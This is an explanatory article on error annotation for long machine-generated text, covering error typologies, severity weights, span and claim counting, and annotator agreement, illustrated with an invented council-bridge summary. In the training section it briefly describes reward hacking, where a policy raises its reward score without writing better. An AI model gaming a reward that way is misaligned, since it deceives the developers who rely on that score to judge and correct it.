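# Error types and severity weights for annotating long generated text

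## What an error annotation scheme records

Error annotation is a way of judging a text by marking its errors one by one. The annotator, a person or a language model, compares the text with whatever it should match, such as the source article for a summary, and records the location, type and severity of each error. A fixed rule then converts these records into a score. Translation and software companies used this method in the 1990s. Researchers later applied it to machine-written news, summaries and long answers, and since 2023 some have used error annotations labeled by type to train language models.

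### One summary and its marks

A small invented example shows what the records look like. A language model has to summarise this item from a local newspaper:

> On 4 March the council voted 7–2 to close the Mill Lane bridge to lorries over 7.5 tonnes from 1 June, after an inspection found cracks in two piers. Buses are exempt. Repairs will cost £1.2 million.

It writes Summary A, which runs to 42 words:

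> On 4 March the council voted 7–2 to close Mill Lane bridge to all traffic from 1 July. An inspection had found cracks in two piers. The piers have cracks. The town is known for its medieval market. Repairs will cost £1.2m.

An annotator who checks Summary A against the newspaper item might produce this list:

| Text marked | Characters | Error type | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all traffic" | 62–73 | factual error | major |
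| "1 July" | 79–85 | factual error | major |
| "The piers have cracks." | 132–154 | repetition | minor |
| "The town is known for its medieval market." | 155–197 | irrelevance | minor |
| nothing to mark: the exemption for buses is missing | none | omission | unsettled |

The positions count characters from zero, and the second number is the first character after the marked text.

The two factual errors would mislead someone acting on the summary. A car driver would take a needless detour, and a haulier who trusted the July date would send a heavy lorry to a closed bridge in June. The repeated sentence and the sentence about the market waste a few seconds of the reader's time. The missing exemption is harder to mark because it is an omission, meaning information that the text should contain but does not, so Summary A has no words for the annotator to highlight. How much the omission matters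 depends on the reader, because a bus passenger would need to know about the exemption and a cyclist would not.

A span is a stretch of text that an annotator marks as containing an error. The annotator picks the error type from an error typology, a list of types with definitions and rules for choosing among them. The severity level indicates how serious the error is. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest in automatic error detection with two severity levels. Its rules define minor errors as imperfections or matters of style that do not change the core message, and major errors as those that confuse the meaning or misrepresent the source. Many schemes add a third level, critical, for the worst errors.

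In formal terms, an annotator starts from four things: the text, the list of categories, the guidelines and the source. The source may be empty if the task concerns only the text itself, as when annotators look for propaganda techniques in news articles. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, write each resulting record as

$$a_i = \langle s_i, e_i, c_i, r_i \rangle$$

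where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the start and end of the span, $c_i$ is its category and $r_i$ is an optional reason. Severity has no slot of its own here. In their translation task "major" and "minor" fill the category slot, so that the record gives the seriousness of an error but not its kind.

Other formats record different fields. Entrants in the WMT contest must give a start, an end and a severity level for every span. The error type is optional and doesn't affect their results. Because they can mark spans only in the translation, they report omissions in a separate field, which holds "minor", "major" or nothing. Under the prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a language model copies out the faulty words and adds a category and a severity level, but gives no positions. The model therefore doesn't have to count characters, but the location can be unclear when a word is repeated, as "cracks"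 is in Summary A, where it occurs twice.

Some researchers attach labels or rewards to segments instead of spans. A segment is a unit that the designers fix in advance, such as a sentence or a clause. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark spans but then reduced the factual marks to one verdict per sentence. Their workers rarely agreed on the exact edges of an error but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. Labeling whole sentences loses some detail. For example, the first sentence of Summary A would get a single "has error" label, although it contains two major errors.

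### From records to a score

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes how annotators use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from translation. They mark the span of each error and assign it a category and a severity level. A formula then calculates the score by giving each error penalty points and adding them up. The number of penalty points for a severity level is its severity weight.

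WMT's 2026 rules use a deduction score. A translation starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, but cannot fall below zero. If the same rule applied to summaries, Summary A would score 75, leaving the buses aside, because it would lose 20 points for its two major errors and 5 for its two minor ones.

Suppose a second model writes a longer summary of the same newspaper item, Summary B. It has 84 words, with seven minor errors and no major ones, so it loses 17.5 points and scores 82.5. Summary B scores higher than Summary A despite having more errors, but it would score lower if every error had the same weight.

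The common alternative to annotating errors is to judge the whole text, either by giving it an overall rating or by choosing between two texts. A rating of three out of five for Summary A would not show that the date is wrong. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, object to ratings for this reason, and to paired comparisons because they show only that one system is better than another. Ratings can also obscure the most important errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate texts and another report errors in them, and found that factual errors lowered the ratings far less than refusals to answer did. Still, judging the whole text can catch things that a list misses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, generated legal documents at three levels of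 quality and gave them to practising lawyers. The lawyers' paired choices matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scores from itemised rubrics, and took less than half the time. Those rubrics were checklists of points to award and deduct, not marks on the text, so the result bears on error annotation only indirectly, but it does count against the assumption that judging a text piece by piece must be more accurate.

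### What people do with the records

The simplest use of error annotations is to find faults so that someone can fix them. A developer who sees two details in one sentence marked "factual error, major" knows where to look. But each annotation is a judgment and may be wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the marked spans, slightly over half contained no error. Workers probably marked details as false when they could not quickly find them in the long source descriptions.

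Careful annotators also disagree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares the spans that different people marked in the same translations, using F1, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical marks. The human annotators reached 0.51 at best, and agreed less on minor errors than on major ones. Tone also affects how many errors annotators find. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write some answers assertively and others cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own closer reading. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive.

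A second use is ranking systems, where error records can change the result. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) showed this with translations from WMT's 2020 contest. Its premise was that anyone who rates a translation is already reacting to errors, so it is better to record the errors and let users decide later how much each kind should count. Professional translators marked errors in ten English-to-German versions of the same texts, three of them by human translators. WMT's official scores had ranked one of the human versions last, but the error marks ranked it third, behind the other two human versions. Some of that change came from who was judging, since professionals also ranked the three human versions highest when they gave plain ratings from 0 to 6.

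The third use is training. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it determines how likely each possible reply to a prompt is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments as numerical scores. In the last step, the policy writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the words in high-scoring answers more likely. This step is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from correct answers to copy.

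The number only approximates what people want, so a policy may find ways to raise it without writing any better, which is called reward hacking. The number is also a coarse signal for a long text. Usually, all of Summary A would receive a single number at its last word, which would not distinguish the wrong date from the correct sentence about the inspection. Error records allow a reward for each segment and each error type, so the first sentence can lose points for its facts while the second gains them.

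### From translation agencies to language models

Two lists of error types spread through the translation trade before MQM. The LISA QA Model, which an association of software localisers began in the 1990s, had 25 types. SAE J2450, published in 2001 for car service manuals, had seven. Both graded errors by severity, so that misspelling "receive" counted less than dropping a "not" from a critical instruction. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) recount in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* that companies used both lists for work they did not suit and altered them freely. After enough alterations, a translation that scored 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

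The European Union project QTLaunchPad compiled MQM, a large catalogue of error types with shared names, from which each user picks the few that suit the job. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013) listed 108 types in an early description, *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, and expected most users to choose no more than twelve. By October 2014 the catalogue had grown to 114. The choice depends on what the text is for. A missing sentence is normally an error in a full translation, but subtitles have to leave things out, so an omission there might count only if it makes the film hard to follow.

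Some years later, researchers applied span annotation to other kinds of machine-written text. Thomson and Reiter used it on computer-generated basketball match reports in 2020. In 2021 Dou and colleagues published Scarecrow, a scheme that crowdworkers used to mark over 41,000 spans in news paragraphs written by machines and people. These texts often had no single correct version to compare against, whereas a translation's source determines what it should convey.

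In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) trained a translation model on error marks that recorded neither error type nor severity. They asked ten people, most of them translation students, to highlight wrong words in German translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The annotators agreed poorly about how much of a sentence was wrong, but training on their marks still improved the model. The marks could not show a missing word, and some annotators asked for a way to mark one.

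Wu and colleagues added error types in 2023. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information, then used all three to train a model that writes long answers to questions. Each annotation recorded an error's category, start and end, but not its severity. Workers took about six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers.

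Language models now produce such records in addition to learning from them. A model that outputs errors with types and severities, or a score derived from them, is a learned evaluator, and finding errors automatically is the whole task in WMT's 2026 contest. Human raters can also start from a model's annotations instead of unmarked text. *MQM Re-Annotation* reports that raters who started from the annotations of a strong automatic system produced better ones with no extra effort.

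## Choosing the error types

An annotator can report only the kinds of error that the typology lists. The record for Summary A used four types: factual error, repetition, irrelevance and omission. Another list would have given different totals for the same 42 words, partly because some faults fit more than one type. For example, the sentence about the medieval market is irrelevant to a reader who wants to know about the bridge, and it is also unsupported, since the newspaper item never mentions a market.

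### Six typologies in use

Dou and colleagues sorted Scarecrow's ten error types into three groups. Language errors cover grammar, repetition, self-contradiction, incoherence and text that strays from the prompt. Factual errors cover bad arithmetic, wrong facts that one could look up, and violations of common sense. Reader issues cover technical jargon and claims that a reader would have to search for online, both of which may be correct.

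*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) adapts MQM to news summaries as PolyTope, which has five error types for accuracy and three for fluency. Annotators choose the error type and which of eight parts of the sentence is at fault, such as the subject or a number, and software looks up the severity level from the two choices.

*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) did not use spans. Three annotators read two answers to the same Russian prompt and gave one of four verdicts on each of ten error types: the first answer is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. These verdicts are enough to rank systems, but a verdict that the first answer is better on repetition doesn't show how often either answer repeats itself.

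A summary of a conversation can contain errors that a summary of an article cannot, such as crediting one speaker with another's words. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines five error types for the conversation as a whole, including swapped speakers and turns reported in the wrong order, and five more for what someone said within a turn.

Chatbot dialogue needs different error types. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, in which annotators decide whether each of 16 labels applies to each chatbot message. The labels include ignoring the user's last message, contradicting the user and lacking empathy. Some describe good or neutral behavior, such as asking a follow-up question.

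*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the six, groups 20 error patterns into seven categories. Scientists found these errors in a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written.

| Scheme | Text judged | Number of types | Unit marked | Severity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow, Dou and colleagues | continuations of news articles | 10 | span | yes, three levels |
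| PolyTope, Huang and colleagues | news summaries | 8, combined with 8 sentence parts | span | yes, by lookup |
| REPA, Pugachev and colleagues | answers to Russian prompts | 10, plus an overall choice | pair of whole answers | no |
| DIAL-SUMMER, Ramnath and colleagues | summaries of conversations | 10 | whole summary, with the faulty sentences noted | no |
| ABC-Eval, Finch and colleagues | chatbot conversations | 16 | one chatbot message | no |
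| Expert scheme, Martin-Boyle and colleagues | answers about scientific papers | 20 in 7 categories | whole answer | no |

Few of these types match across schemes. Huidrom and Belz (2022) surveyed error annotation for automatically generated text and found little agreement on how many types to distinguish or how finely to divide them. Their later review of content errors found nearly complete agreement on the top-level types (omission, addition and substitution) but less agreement at lower levels.

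Most of Summary A's faults fit those three types easily. "All traffic" and "1 July" are substitutions, the market sentence is an addition, and the missing exemption for buses is an omission. The repeated sentence about the cracks is harder to classify, because it adds no content and gets none wrong. A scheme that covers only errors of meaning can leave repetition out, but a scheme for judging how well a summary reads needs a type for it. The narrower scheme is still useful for comparing the errors of very different systems. *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) applies one typology of semantic errors to 15 systems that turn structured data into sentences, from hand-written rules to large language models.

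### Theory or observed errors

Designers can start from an account of what a good text does and treat each kind of departure from it as an error type. *CoPrUS* (2024) traces this approach in research on dialogue. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the other person needs. Breaking one of these maxims then counts as an error. Paek built a scheme in 2003 with four levels of understanding between speakers, each of which has to succeed before the next can. Higashinaka and colleagues published a typology for chatbots in 2015 and revised it in 2019 and 2021, using analyses of real errors as well as theory. Finch and colleagues took many of their labels from the 2021 version.

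A type chosen in advance may match almost no errors. Huang and colleagues used PolyTope on the output of ten summarization systems and counted 2,369 omissions, two word-form errors and no word-order errors. An unused type can still be worth keeping. DIAL-SUMMER has a type for guesses about a speaker's gender or race, and none of its 192 summaries contained one. The speakers in those conversations were named only "Human" and "Assistant", so there was little to base a guess on. Ramnath and colleagues kept the type because they had seen the error in other data.

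The alternative is to read faulty text first and then name the errors found in it. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (2023) does this on a small scale. All the authors separately labeled ten dialogues, about a tenth of the data, then discussed them until they agreed on a list of six error types. One author labeled the full set alone, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have applied the list the same way.

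Dou and colleagues combined the two approaches. They began with linguistic analysis and errors they had seen in generated text, then revised the list over several pilots in which 30 crowdworkers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. They also required that ordinary people be able to use each type after an hour or two of training.

The error types that annotators find depend on who the annotators are. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists and a model developer label problems in 68 answers. They produced 49 different labels, but the developer and the scientists shared only 20 of them, while the developer alone used 14 and the scientists alone used 15. When one answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones, the developer noted missing detail, and the scientist also saw that the order of the tests was wrong. Ten more scientists then judged answers about their own papers.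 Their comments fit the seven existing categories but added new patterns within them, such as invented equations.

Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each faulty output and describes the most important problem in its own words. It then sorts the descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing type or creating a new one with a name and a short definition. On 297 outputs that the researchers had labeled by hand, the stronger models found the labeled problem about two-thirds of the time, and the smallest model less than a third of the time.

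Starting without a list of error types can reveal faults that nobody would have thought to include. When Chirkova and colleagues tried the method on questions about dates, the most common problem in the first report was that the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they gave the date as well as the letter of the right option. After two rounds of changes based on the reports, the score rose from 4% to 62%. But asking a model for error types has a risk. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) uses a prompt that requires the model to name and define the error type shared by a group of dialogues and doesn't let it refuse, so the model would presumably give a plausible name even to a group with little in common.

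### Few types or many

In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) argue for a short list of error types. They reduced the types in earlier datasets to five kinds of factual error: a wrong action or relation, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, an unclear reference, and added information. They reasoned that a simple list is easier for language models to use, and that finer types mean different things in different datasets.

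The experiments support using a list of error types, but they don't show that five types are better than fifteen. With the same underlying model, a plain instruction to judge consistency averaged 56.5 across five kinds of document. A prompt that explained the five types averaged 58.1, and this rose to 59.9 when the model checked long summaries in pieces of about 30 words.

Ramnath and colleagues come closer to testing the choice of list. They asked four models to find summary sentences that the conversation did not support, using either a basic definition or a list of specific error types. For whole summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.4% with the basic definition and 68.4% with the DIAL-SUMMER types, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 gained about one point, and did equally well with a different typology. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 64.4% to 61.0%. The gains may overstate the benefit of the DIAL-SUMMER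 types, because the annotators who supplied the correct answers had used the same types.

A long list also makes each count smaller and less reliable. Dou and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 generated paragraphs from their data, each with about ten sets of annotations, and counted the errors of each type. Grammar errors averaged 126 per sample, with a standard deviation of 17. Arithmetic errors averaged 8.5, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so a system with eleven arithmetic errors could easily be no worse than one with six. Splitting any common type into enough subtypes would make the counts similarly unreliable.

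Applying many labels also takes time. Finch and colleagues divided their 16 labels into eight separate tasks so that nobody had to keep more than four definitions in mind, but this meant eight passes through each conversation. Even the shorter set they finally recommended took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight qualities.

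Recording fine types that fit inside broader ones keeps both levels available for analysis. Dou and colleagues encourage later users to merge labels or use coarser groups when that suits their data. If annotators record only "factual error", separating wrong dates from wrong names later means annotating the text again. Fine distinctions are worth the effort only where they will change what someone does. Scarecrow has one type for all grammar and usage errors, because large models made few of them by then, and three for factual errors.

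### Cause, form or effect

The same error can be named for its form, its cause or its effect. Calling "1 July" in Summary A a wrong date describes its form. Calling it a hallucination suggests a cause, that the model made the date up. Calling it misleading describes its effect on a haulier who plans by it.

The cause of an error is hard to see in the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues include a category for system failures in their scheme, but they left it out of their questions to the ten scientists because recognizing such a failure requires knowing how language models work. A developer who can inspect the system may still want to record causes. In a system that searches documents before answering, a wrong date might come from a failed search or from a misreading of the right page, which would need different fixes.

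Error types named by their effect can be too broad. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped "misleading" from the labels they had collected because so many kinds of error can mislead. In a scheme that grades severity, such a type would also duplicate the severity level.

Effects also vary with the reader. Scarecrow's annotators mark a factual error if they know that a statement is wrong, and "needs Google", a kind of reader issue, if they would have to look it up, which their instructions forbid. An annotator who knows about an obscure official can therefore mark a false sentence about them as a factual error, while everyone else marks it as "needs Google". Such labels are a fair record of what readers notice but a poor measure of how much of the text is false. Annotators marked more reader issues in human-written news than in text from any of the models.

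"Viewpoint distortion" is a borderline case in DIAL-SUMMER. It means that a summary presents something a speaker said as an established fact, which 20.8% of the summaries did. This hardly matters in a summary of casual chat, but it might in a record of a customer's call to a bank. Ramnath and colleagues leave users to decide whether it counts as an error for their purpose. Types named by form are the safest default, because two annotators can check them against the source without first agreeing on who the reader is.

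### When two types fit

The market sentence in Summary A is both irrelevant and unsupported, so annotators need a rule for which type takes precedence. If irrelevance does, they record one irrelevant sentence and no unsupported ones, and otherwise the reverse. Given a hundred summaries like this one, a developer would see either a hundred irrelevant sentences or a hundred unsupported ones, depending on the rule, and would probably try to fix a different problem in each case.

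Published definitions differ on this case. PolyTope's "addition" covers irrelevant material taken from the source, and the market isn't in the source. PolyTope's type for outside information also requires the content to be factually incorrect. If the town really is known for its market, the sentence fits neither definition as written. Xu and colleagues define "addition" as a fact that nothing in the source supports, which fits the market sentence. Comparing addition counts between the two schemes would therefore be meaningless, even though the label is the same.

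Substitutions more often fit several error types at once. Writing "1 July" where the source has "1 June" leaves out the right date and adds a wrong one, so an annotator could record an omission, an addition and a substitution for a single error. In an example from DIAL-SUMMER, a summary changes a request for a steak and mushroom recipe to one for steak and tofu. Ramnath and colleagues label this "changed meaning", although the summary also omits the mushrooms and adds tofu, which nobody mentioned. A sensible rule is to choose the type that covers the whole error, here substitution, and to record an omission or an addition only when nothing has been replaced.

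Scarecrow's definitions settle some overlaps between error types. A statement that contradicts the prompt is off-prompt, and one that contradicts the model's own earlier text is a self-contradiction. Annotators may choose "incoherent" only for confusing text that fits none of the other language errors. Without such a limit, a broad type can also cover errors that belong to narrower types. Ramnath and colleagues criticize the "contradiction" type in an earlier typology for this reason, since a summary that gives the wrong name or tense also contradicts the conversation.

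Designers can avoid choosing between error types by letting annotators apply several at once, as Finch and colleagues, Ramnath and colleagues, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues do. Scarecrow allows only one type per span but lets spans overlap, so an annotator can mark the same words twice. Keeping both labels preserves more information, but it can penalize the text twice for one sentence. Under WMT's 2026 rule, Summary A scores 75 with the market sentence counted as one minor error, but it would score 72.5 if the sentence counted as two, one for irrelevance and one for lack of support.

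Multiple labels make agreement harder to measure too. *ChatChecker* (2025), a system for testing chatbots that uses the Higashinaka typology, applies two measures from an earlier contest. Exact match asks whether the two sets of types are identical. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the predicted types that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct types that the prediction includes. Suppose the reference labels for the market sentence are irrelevant and unsupported, and an evaluator gives only irrelevant. Exact match is zero. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so

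$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Exact match treats this as a complete failure, although the evaluator found the fault and named one of its two aspects correctly.

### Faults with no type

Summary A has another fault, an unclear reference, that none of the four original types covers. "Repairs will cost £1.2m" comes straight after the sentence about the medieval market, so a hasty reader might think the market needs repairing. The sentence is true, relevant and new, and nothing is missing from it. An annotator would have to ignore the problem, mislabel it as a "factual error", or use an "other" type if there is one.

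DIAL-SUMMER deliberately leaves out grammar and fluency because current models write good English, though Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for other languages. This omission is reasonable as long as nobody takes the absence of recorded grammar errors as evidence of good grammar. A list made for one subject can also miss important errors in another. For example, a typology for council news would not prompt an annotator to check the dose in a summary of a medical appointment.

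A missing type can also keep people from noticing a fault. Martin-Boyle and colleagues first let their ten scientists criticize the answers freely, then gave them a list of questions based on the scheme. Only one scientist had noticed false citation details without the questions. With them, eight did according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five. No group reread the answers without the questions, so some of the improvement may come from the second reading. The number of scientists who found misreadings of the papers could not rise, because all ten had already found examples unaided. The list seems to have helped most with errors that experts don't usually look for.

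If error counts become a training reward, a fault that has no type costs the policy nothing.

### Testing a draft

A trial on a few dozen texts will expose many of these problems. The simplest check is the share of marks that annotators put under "other". A high share suggests that a type is missing, but a low share is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since annotators may have put odd cases under the nearest type. Scarecrow and DIAL-SUMMER both require annotators to write a short reason for each mark. Designers can use such reasons to see what the "other" marks have in common and whether any marks under the named types don't belong there.

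For the next check, two annotators mark the same texts, and the designers count each combination of types chosen for the spans that both marked. Suppose that at least one annotator chose irrelevant or unsupported for 50 of these spans. The two agreed on irrelevant for 14 spans and on unsupported for 16, and they chose different types for the other 20. A 40% rate of disagreement is too high for the separate counts to mean much. If most of the 20 disagreements are between irrelevant and unsupported, the designers should write a rule for which type takes precedence or merge the two.

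In Scarecrow, agreement between annotators varied widely by error type. When one annotator marked words as repetition, 88% of those words carried the same label in the combined marks of the other nine. For errors of common sense, the figure was 17%. Where the labels didn't match, the other annotators may have chosen another type or seen no error, and these cases can be distinguished only in the table of combinations.

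Overall agreement can look high for an error type simply because the type is rare. About 99% of the words in Scarecrow have no mark for bad arithmetic, so annotators agree almost perfectly by leaving those words unmarked. Dou and colleagues therefore also measured how often a word that one annotator had marked with a given type was marked with the same type by someone else. The figure was 12% for one type and 61% for another. REPA's agreement figures need the same caution. At least two of its three annotators gave the same verdict in every case for harmfulness, self-contradiction and refusal, but in only 89.3% of cases for factuality. The perfect agreement may mostly reflect how rarely those three faults occur.

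Finch and colleagues tested their 16 labels the most thoroughly. They measured agreement on 100 conversations that two people had labeled. For importance, they checked how well each label predicted quality ratings from the people who had talked to the chatbot. For sensitivity, they counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed on each label. For distinctness, they put all the labels into one statistical model of quality and removed them one by one to see what each added beyond the others. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) later used only the nine labels that had proved most informative.

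These tests can give opposite results. Factual errors separated all six pairs of chatbots at the usual 5% significance level but predicted users' ratings poorly. Common-sense errors separated only two pairs but were among the strongest predictors of the ratings. A designer who kept only the types that predict ratings might drop factual errors, which would be a mistake in most uses. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors affect ratings only weakly, so it is better to judge an error type's importance by what the text is for.

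It also helps to give annotators some good human writing without telling them who wrote it. Dou and colleagues did this with real news articles. Apart from reader issues, annotators marked "off-prompt" most often, even though the texts were the real continuations of the articles' first sentences. Dou and colleagues suspect that many of these marks were false alarms and recommend refining the type.

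## Deciding where one error ends and the next begins

Annotators who agree on everything that is wrong with a text can still report different numbers of errors. In Summary A, the words "all traffic" are false, and the exemption for buses is missing. The omission may be a second error or just another effect of the false phrase, so one annotator counts five errors and another counts four. Under WMT's 2026 rule, Summary A scores 75 with four errors. With five, it scores 72.5 if the omission is minor, or 65 if it is major.

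A simple test of whether two errors are separate is to correct one and see whether the other remains. If Summary A had "lorries over 7.5 tonnes" instead of "all traffic", it would no longer mislead a bus passenger, but it still wouldn't mention the exemption. There are five errors if the summary has to convey the exemption, and four if it only has to avoid misleading people.

### Rules for marking spans

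Freitag and colleagues told their translators to be as fine-grained as possible, so two mistranslated words in a sentence counted as two errors. When one stretch of text had several things wrong with it, the translators recorded only the most severe. If errors tied for most severe, they recorded the type listed first in the typology. *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same rule for translations into Chinese languages, but its annotators broke ties by recording the leftmost error. Both rules prevent double counting, but Freitag's skews the totals toward types near the top of the list, while *SiniticMTError*'s skews them toward errors that come early in the stretch. Scarecrow lets spans overlap, which avoids the skew but allows double counting.

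Freitag and colleagues also limited each segment to its five worst errors, so that long segments would not dominate the scores. A segment with ten major errors therefore scores the same as one with five. If a segment was too garbled to separate its errors, the translators marked all of it as a single error, with the same penalty as five major ones. Such a cap has little effect on good translations, but it can leave out many errors in poor ones. The Cantonese sentences in *SiniticMTError* have 6.38 marked spans on average, against 1.93 for the Mandarin ones. A cap can also raise the score of a long text with many minor errors. If an annotator treated all of Summary B as one segment, two of its seven minor errors would go unrecorded, and its score under WMT's rule would rise from 82.5 to 87.5.

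A yes-or-no label for each sentence removes the need to separate errors within it. Three of Summary A's five sentences contain an error, so the count is three. But the count now depends on how the text is divided into sentences. If the model had put the closure date in its own sentence, the count would be four, even though the mistakes would be the same.

The length of a span matters if the score depends on how much text the errors cover. Dou and colleagues asked for the smallest span that contained the problem, because analysts can widen a span later but can't narrow it. For repetition and self-contradiction, annotators also marked the earlier passage being repeated or contradicted. Dou and colleagues mainly measured the share of words that the spans covered. When they counted spans instead, the models ranked differently for repetition, self-contradiction and technical jargon. GPT-3 repeated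 itself about as often as smaller models, but its repetitions were longer. In Summary A, the two minor errors with spans cover twelve words and the two major ones only four, so scoring by coverage alone would give the minor errors three times the weight of the major ones.

### Repeated and connected errors

A longer summary of the bridge story might mention the closure date in five sentences and get it wrong every time. WMT's rule would deduct 50 points if these count as five major errors, or 10 if they count as one. Marking all five is useful because an editor has to fix each one and a reader who skims may see only one. But the model probably made a single mistake, and five deductions would lower its score for mentioning the date often. Annotators can mark every occurrence and link the marks, so that the scoring formula can treat them as one error.

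An error can also cause a different one. Suppose Summary A added that the closure would begin 119 days after the vote. That is the correct interval between 4 March and 1 July, but the sentence is false because the real closure date is 89 days after the vote. In a similar case, Freitag and colleagues counted translation errors as usual even when mistakes in the source text had caused them. This makes sense if the score is meant to describe what the reader receives. A developer looking for causes would want only the wrong date recorded, unless the summary had also miscalculated the interval, for example by writing 109 days.

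Contradictions are easy to count when a source shows which passage is wrong. If the source gave the date as 1 June, and Summary A gave it as 1 July at the beginning and 1 June at the end, the annotator would mark only the first. Without a source, either passage could be the error. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had a language model search whole translations for names and terms that appeared in conflicting forms. The model chose the form that didn't fit the rest of the document and marked every occurrence of it. This is a workable rule for consistency, but if a translation misspells a name four times and spells it correctly once, the model could mark the correct spelling as the error.

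The consistency check changed the scores of 10.1% of the items, but no translation system's average rank changed by more than 0.2. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to the model's difficulty tracking names across long documents. They had no human annotations to compare with, so it is unclear whether the changed scores were better. In their format, some errors spread over several places had no single start and end, so they counted toward the score but were missing from the list of spans.

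Badly ordered sentences are even harder to mark. If the last of five sentences should have come first, moving it would solve the problem, but all five are in the wrong position, so an annotator could reasonably record one error or five. Summary A has a mild version of this fault, because its reference to repairs would be clear if the last sentence came before the one about the market. No particular words are wrong, so any span would be arbitrary.

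### Counting claims instead of spans

Many researchers who check facts avoid spans and count atomic claims, short statements that each hold one piece of information. A language model reads the text, often a sentence at a time, and lists its claims, replacing words such as "it" with the names they stand for. A second step compares each claim with the evidence. The usual score is factual precision:

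$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{claims that the evidence supports}}{\text{all extracted claims}}$$

Unlike a raw error count, this takes the length of the text into account, but it depends on how the extractor divides the text into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give an example of two sentences about France, one on its location and one on its population in 2026 without the overseas departments. One extractor finds two claims in them and another finds four. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision, is sensitive to such differences.

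Summary A can likewise produce several scores. The simplest extractor would turn each sentence into one claim. A more detailed one would split the first sentence into four claims: the date of the vote, its result, the traffic affected and the start of the closure. It might also add two trivial claims, that the council held a vote and that the vote concerned Mill Lane bridge.

| Claims extracted from Summary A | Supported | Total | Factual precision |
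|---|---|---|---|
| One per sentence | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| First sentence split into four | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Two trivial claims added | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Trivial and repeated claims then removed | 4 | 7 | 57.1% |

Checking claims also catches fewer kinds of error than marking error spans. A span annotator would mark the repeated sentence about the cracks as an error, but here it counts as another supported claim and raises the score. The confusion about the repairs goes unrecorded if the extractor writes "Repairs to the bridge will cost £1.2m." The missing exemption also goes unrecorded, because the extractor lists only what the summary contains.

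### How large a claim should be

A large claim fails if any detail in it is wrong. The first sentence of Summary A gives the correct date and result of the vote, but gets no credit for them if scored as a single claim. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger therefore check a statement together with its details but score each part separately. They tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using five models for extraction and checking. Their scores were closer to the human scores than those of two other methods in every case. However, their average error was less than one percentage point below that of the method with larger claims, and the human scores were based on small facts, which probably favored scoring the parts separately.

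Splitting text into small claims can lose the connections between facts. "Repairs will cost £1.2 million because buses are exempt" is false, although both halves are true. These connections matter in medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on several findings together. In *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators regrouped 5,755 atomic claims from medical answers into 2,524 larger units. They merged claims that formed a list of features, a chain of cause and effect, or a conclusion and the findings behind it. They kept an isolated false claim separate so that it would not get lost among the true ones around it. Their groupings were fairly consistent, scoring 0.723 on a measure where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement.

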